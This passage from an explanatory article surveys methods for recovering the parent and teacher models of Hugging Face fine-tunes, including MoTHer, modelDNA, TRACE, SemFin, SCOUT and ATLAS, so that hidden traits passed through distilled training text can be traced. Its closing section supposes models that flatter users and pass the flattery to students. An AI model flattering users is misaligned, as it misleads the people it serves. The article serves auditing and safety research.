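The trace is incomplete, but ChatGPT and the Mamba model almost certainly share no weights, so visible habits are more likely to have passed between them than a hidden signal.

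The trace is also a reason to check the model's benchmark scores. UltraFeedback contained most of the TruthfulQA test, so this model may have trained on the same questions as the Mistral fine-tunes. It isn't related to them, so a search of Mistral's descendants would have missed it.

A harmful trait is hard to trace when a model's entry doesn't show which models wrote its training data. Suppose researchers found such a trait in a model that had written some of UltraFeedback's answers. They could see from the declared dataset that `mamba-2.8b-zephyr` might be affected. To find out whether it had trained on that model's answers, they would have to search the dataset, which would work only if its maker had recorded which model wrote each answer. Most models would be harder to check than this one, because uploaders named the training datasets for only about one model in 14 on the Hub.

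## Recovering parents and teachers that the model card omits

A model's origins can sometimes be recovered even when its model card leaves them out. A table of Hub metadata hosted on Hugging Face, collected up to March 2025, lists no base model for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had more than 2 million downloads. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* reports that DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a version specialised for mathematics, and trained it on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's name suggests a different parent, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B.

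When a model card omits a fine-tune's origins, researchers have to identify both the parent that supplied its weights and the teacher that generated its training text. They have developed separate methods for each, because evidence of the parent is mainly in the fine-tune's weights, while evidence of the teacher is mainly in the text the fine-tune produces.

### Family trees from weights

Model Tree Heritage Recovery (MoTHer), which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen introduced in 2024, reconstructs a family tree by comparing weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, describe how it works:

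1. A program measures the distance between the weights of every two models. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly, so a parent and child should be close together.
2. It uses the kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how common extreme values are, to decide which of two models came first.
3. A standard procedure, the Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm, finds the tree of arrows that connects all the models at the lowest total cost.

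Suppose one developer fine-tunes Heron to make A, and another fine-tunes A to make C. If Heron and A are 3 units apart, A and C are 4 apart, and Heron and C are 5 apart, the tree with the smallest total distance correctly links Heron to A and A to C. But distance is the same in both directions, so the same numbers would fit equally well if C were the ancestor, and MoTHer also needs kurtosis to determine which model came first.

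MoTHer performed very well on a collection of models created to test it. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) tried it on image models and found that subtle differences between the children could cause it to make errors. MoTHer also can't represent a merged model, which has several parents.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares weights without downloading the whole model. For a 7B model, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. It samples weights from the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare them directly with samples from 37 known base models. In a test on 13 models with documented origins, it chose the correct parent from eight candidates every time, and none of 107 wrong pairings passed its threshold.

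The test was small, and the tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It may also be unable to tell whether a fine-tune comes from version 0.1 or 0.3 of Mistral-7B, because those two models are closely related.

The same samples can reveal the recipe of a merge. If two siblings have weights θ₀ + δ₁ and θ₀ + δ₂, a merge of them is roughly

θ = θ₀ + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂

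The program subtracts the base weights θ₀ and finds the shares α₁ and α₂ that fit best. Without the subtraction, the siblings' weights would look almost identical and the estimated shares would be mostly noise. Monarch-7B's maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and Bin Adil and Aamir recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

This works only with the right list of candidates. When the list included older ancestors of AlphaMonarch-7B but left out its immediate parent, the program assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. That number came from common ancestry rather than from anything the developer had mixed in.

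Bin Adil and Aamir also say that no weight-based method can detect training on another model's text. This may be slightly too strong for siblings, since Ichinose and colleagues found that training on a relative's answers moved a student's weights a little closer to the teacher's. But two siblings trained on similar chat data could also move in similar directions, so a small shift towards a model's weights wouldn't show that it was the teacher.

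### Fine-tuning paths from changes in likelihood

Ogawa and colleagues propose TRACE, a method for models available only through an online service that returns probabilities but not weights. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and models descended from it should inherit much of the increase.

For each task τ, TRACE measures how much better model *m* predicts the examples than model *f* does:

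g_τ(*f* → *m*) = average of [S_m(*x*, *y*) − S_f(*x*, *y*)]

Here S is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer *y* after the prompt *x*. If *f* is the parent of *m*, only the task used to make *m* should show a large gain. The main version, TRACE-Edge, therefore scores each possible parent and child by

s(*f* → *m*) = g₁ − max(g₂, |g_min|)

where g₁ and g₂ are the largest and second-largest gains and g_min is the smallest. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Heron on mathematics to make M, then fine-tunes M on translation to make T. With invented gains, the scores are:

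| Proposed parent → child | Mathematics | Translation | Summarisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → T (correct) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Heron → T (skips a generation) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| T → M (backwards) | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The Chu–Liu/Edmonds algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score. Another version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model has improved over the base and looks for a parent whose list has all but one of the child's tasks.

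Ogawa and colleagues tested both versions on 25 trees they had made from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each tree had seven or nine models, fine-tuned through LoRA adapters on tasks such as mathematics, summarisation and translation. The table gives the share of parents identified correctly when the program already knew the base:

| Method | Using the training examples | Using new examples of the same tasks |
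|---|---|---|
| Assuming every model came directly from the base | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Comparing the models' predicted next tokens | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |

Most of the advantage disappears without the original training examples, because the traces of earlier fine-tuning become hard to detect. The sign of the gain correctly indicated an ancestor's task in 92% of cases with those examples, compared with 46% with new ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B trees, TRACE-Edge identified only 23.3% of parents from new examples, which was worse than assuming every model came directly from the base. When the program also had to identify the base model, its overall accuracy on new examples fell to 47.5%.

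TRACE also needs every model in the tree and a list of every task used to train them, and it can't handle merges. These conditions are hard to meet on the Hub, where few uploaders name their training data. But most users there can download the weights, which are better evidence. In the same 25 trees, a simple comparison of weight distances found every parent-child pair, but not which of the two models was the parent.

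### What semantic fingerprinting fills in

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller files, the configuration files that come with most language models on the Hub and that software needs to load them. Modifying a model often changes which settings its configuration file contains. For example, quantizing a model adds settings for numerical precision, while other derivatives drop general text-generation settings such as `temperature`.

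The method, SemFin, gives the names of these settings and the model's tags to a classifier, which predicts missing metadata such as the licence or the kind of derivation. Ajibode and colleagues filled in missing labels for 167,089 of the 317,133 language models they studied. The number of traceable chains of derivation roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. They describe this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final total that the predictions added.

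SemFin took links between models that were already on record and predicted whether each was a fine-tune, a merge, a quantized copy or something else. It did not discover new parents, so a model with an unknown parent remains unconnected. The predictions still help with tracing traits, because a fine-tune could have learned from a teacher's text, while a quantized copy usually could not. After the predictions, fine-tuning was the most common pattern, at 56.6%.

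### Reading the parent's name from the card

Uploaders who leave `base_model` blank sometimes mention the parent elsewhere on the card. Podstawski (2026) measured how much such mentions help identify the parent in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, which examines HuggingBench, a set of tests built from a December 2024 copy of the Hub's records. In HuggingBench's lineage-tracing test, a program receives a derived model and ranks the possible base models.

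The simplest method, which requires no training, extracts every model identifier from the card's text and ranks them in order of appearance. Podstawski compared it with TransE, which learns from a graph of links among models, datasets, papers and users. TransE gives each item a position and each type of link a fixed step, so that adding the "fine-tuned from" step to a child's position should give a point close to its parent.

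The measure is mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1/rankᵢ

where rankᵢ is the position of the correct base in the list for model *i*, and *N* is the number of models tested. If the correct answers are in first, second and fourth place for three models, the score is (1 + ½ + ¼)/3, or about 0.58. A correct answer that is missing from the list counts as zero.

Reading the model cards scored 0.542 and TransE scored 0.549. Card reading found the correct base for 54.3% of the models, nearly always ranking it first, and scored zero on the rest. TransE ranked the correct base first for only 44.2% of the models but often placed it near the top. Listing the names from the card first and then TransE's suggestions raised the score to 0.831.

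Reading the card can't identify a parent that the card doesn't mention, so a good average score for this method isn't evidence that it works on such cards. The combined score looks more promising, because nearly all of the increase from 0.542 to 0.831 came from the 45.7% of models whose cards did not identify the base. This implies an average reciprocal rank of about 0.63 for those models.

Every test model in HuggingBench had a documented parent, because the benchmark stripped the metadata block from the models' cards but used the recorded parent as the correct answer. The graph also contained other links that could help TransE. Someone who leaves `base_model` blank may have left the other fields blank too, and TransE would then have little information to use.

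The audit also found a serious error in HuggingBench's separate test of model recommendations. In three of its four supporting graphs, mismatched identifiers attached facts to the wrong models, datasets or applications. The files passed routine checks, and only a comparison of names exposed the problem. Anyone who combines several sources of Hub metadata to trace a model could make the same mistake.

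### Identifying the teacher from its student

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on text from five candidate teachers. They tried to identify each student's teacher from sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Measuring the similarity between the student's text and each candidate's text worked barely better than chance.

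*Retrospective Distillation Attribution* presents SCOUT, a method that also uses parts of speech but ignores sequences that all the candidates use at similar rates and adjusts for candidates whose writing resembles everyone's. It can also return no teacher. Its main test used 12 public models that other groups had made by further training DeepSeek's R1-trained 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, in ten cases without any more text from R1. SCOUT still traced all 12 to R1, using either mathematics or conversation prompts, and correctly did not choose R1 for the two Qwen models from before DeepSeek's training. A teacher's style can therefore survive later training, though all 12 models had the same teacher.

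Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use probabilities instead of style. Each candidate teacher writes answers to a set of questions, and every answer *y* gets the score

log P(*y*; student) − log P(*y*; reference)

averaged over its tokens. The reference is an earlier version of the student, ideally the model it started from. The teacher is probably the candidate whose answers gained the most. The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that Rawat and colleagues trained, with four candidates, and for seven public models trained on R1's output, with ten candidates. In one test, 32 training examples were enough.

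Identifying the teacher depends heavily on having suitable text and a suitable reference. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, they could not identify the teacher of any of the seven public models. SCOUT's developers tried the same method on their 12 models with the wrong reference, a version that had already learned from R1. On mathematics prompts, it identified the correct teacher for only three of them. Finding the teacher may therefore require finding the parent first.

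Rawat and colleagues also don't know which model their method would identify if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it, as QwQ and GPT-4o-mini did for Sky-T1.

A list of candidates may not include the true teacher. Rawat and colleagues' stricter test, which names a teacher only when the evidence is strong, identified the teachers of 13 of their 19 students. It succeeded for all 12 students taught by the two reasoning models but for only one of the seven taught by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also treats the problem as a choice from a fixed list, and its method requires the student's weights and access to each candidate.

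*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) identifies only the teacher's family. Its method, ATLAS, learns how GPT, Claude and Gemini models each write, then finds which family best explains a student's text. It matched all six public students with known teachers to the right family, attributing 63.3% to 93.6% of each student's texts to that family. It also matched 85.2% of the texts from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 to Claude, which fits with earlier Kimi models calling themselves Claude. But ATLAS chose among only three families, so this result shows a resemblance and doesn't establish where Moonshot got its training data.

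### Telling sibling teachers apart

For hidden signals, the most important candidate teachers are other fine-tunes of the student's base model, and none of the accuracy figures above measures how well a method can choose among them. ATLAS treats each family as a single candidate. Wadhwa and colleagues included two sizes of Llama 3, but their weights were trained separately. SCOUT's developers warn that successive releases, or models trained on one another's output, may write too similarly to be told apart reliably.

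Siblings can be easy to distinguish when their training data differed greatly. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and could then tell the two copies apart almost perfectly. Two light fine-tunes that both write correct arithmetic would be much harder to tell apart, and a list of numbers has no parts of speech to compare. Rawat and colleagues' method does not depend on style in the same way, but siblings' answers may be so alike that a student's probabilities rise almost equally for all of them.

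### What each method needs

| Method | What it identifies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| MoTHer | Parents and the direction of descent | Weights of all the models |
| modelDNA | A likely ancestor, or the shares in a merge | Samples of the weights and a list of candidates |
| TRACE | Parents and the direction of descent | Token probabilities, all the models in the tree, a list of tasks and preferably the training examples |
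| SemFin | The kind of derivation | A configuration file, tags and an already recorded parent |
| Card reading | A parent | A card that mentions it |
| SCOUT | A teacher | Text from the student and from each candidate |
| Rawat and colleagues' method | A teacher | Token probabilities from the student and an earlier version, and full answers from each candidate |
| ATLAS | A teacher's family | Text from the student and a large sample from each family |

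On the Hub, a developer could first use the weights to find the parent, then use that parent as the reference when testing possible teachers. Finding the teacher is harder because it could be any model that writes text, including a private fine-tune.

### Why a shared base doesn't show that a trait passed

Suppose A and B both flatter users, and a weight comparison confirms that both descend from Heron. The shared base makes it more plausible that B picked up the flattery from hidden signals in A's text. But it doesn't show that B was trained on that text, because Heron fine-tunes whose developers never used it have the same base. B could also have inherited the flattery from Heron, learned it from another dataset or developed it during its own training.

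Evidence that A was B's teacher would make the explanation more likely but wouldn't prove it. In the number-sequence experiments, some students acquired none of the trait even though they shared a base model with the teacher and trained only on its output.

Identifying a model's parent and teacher is most useful for setting up a comparison with a control student. The control starts from the parent's weights, and knowing the teacher lets researchers work out which answers in the training data to replace.
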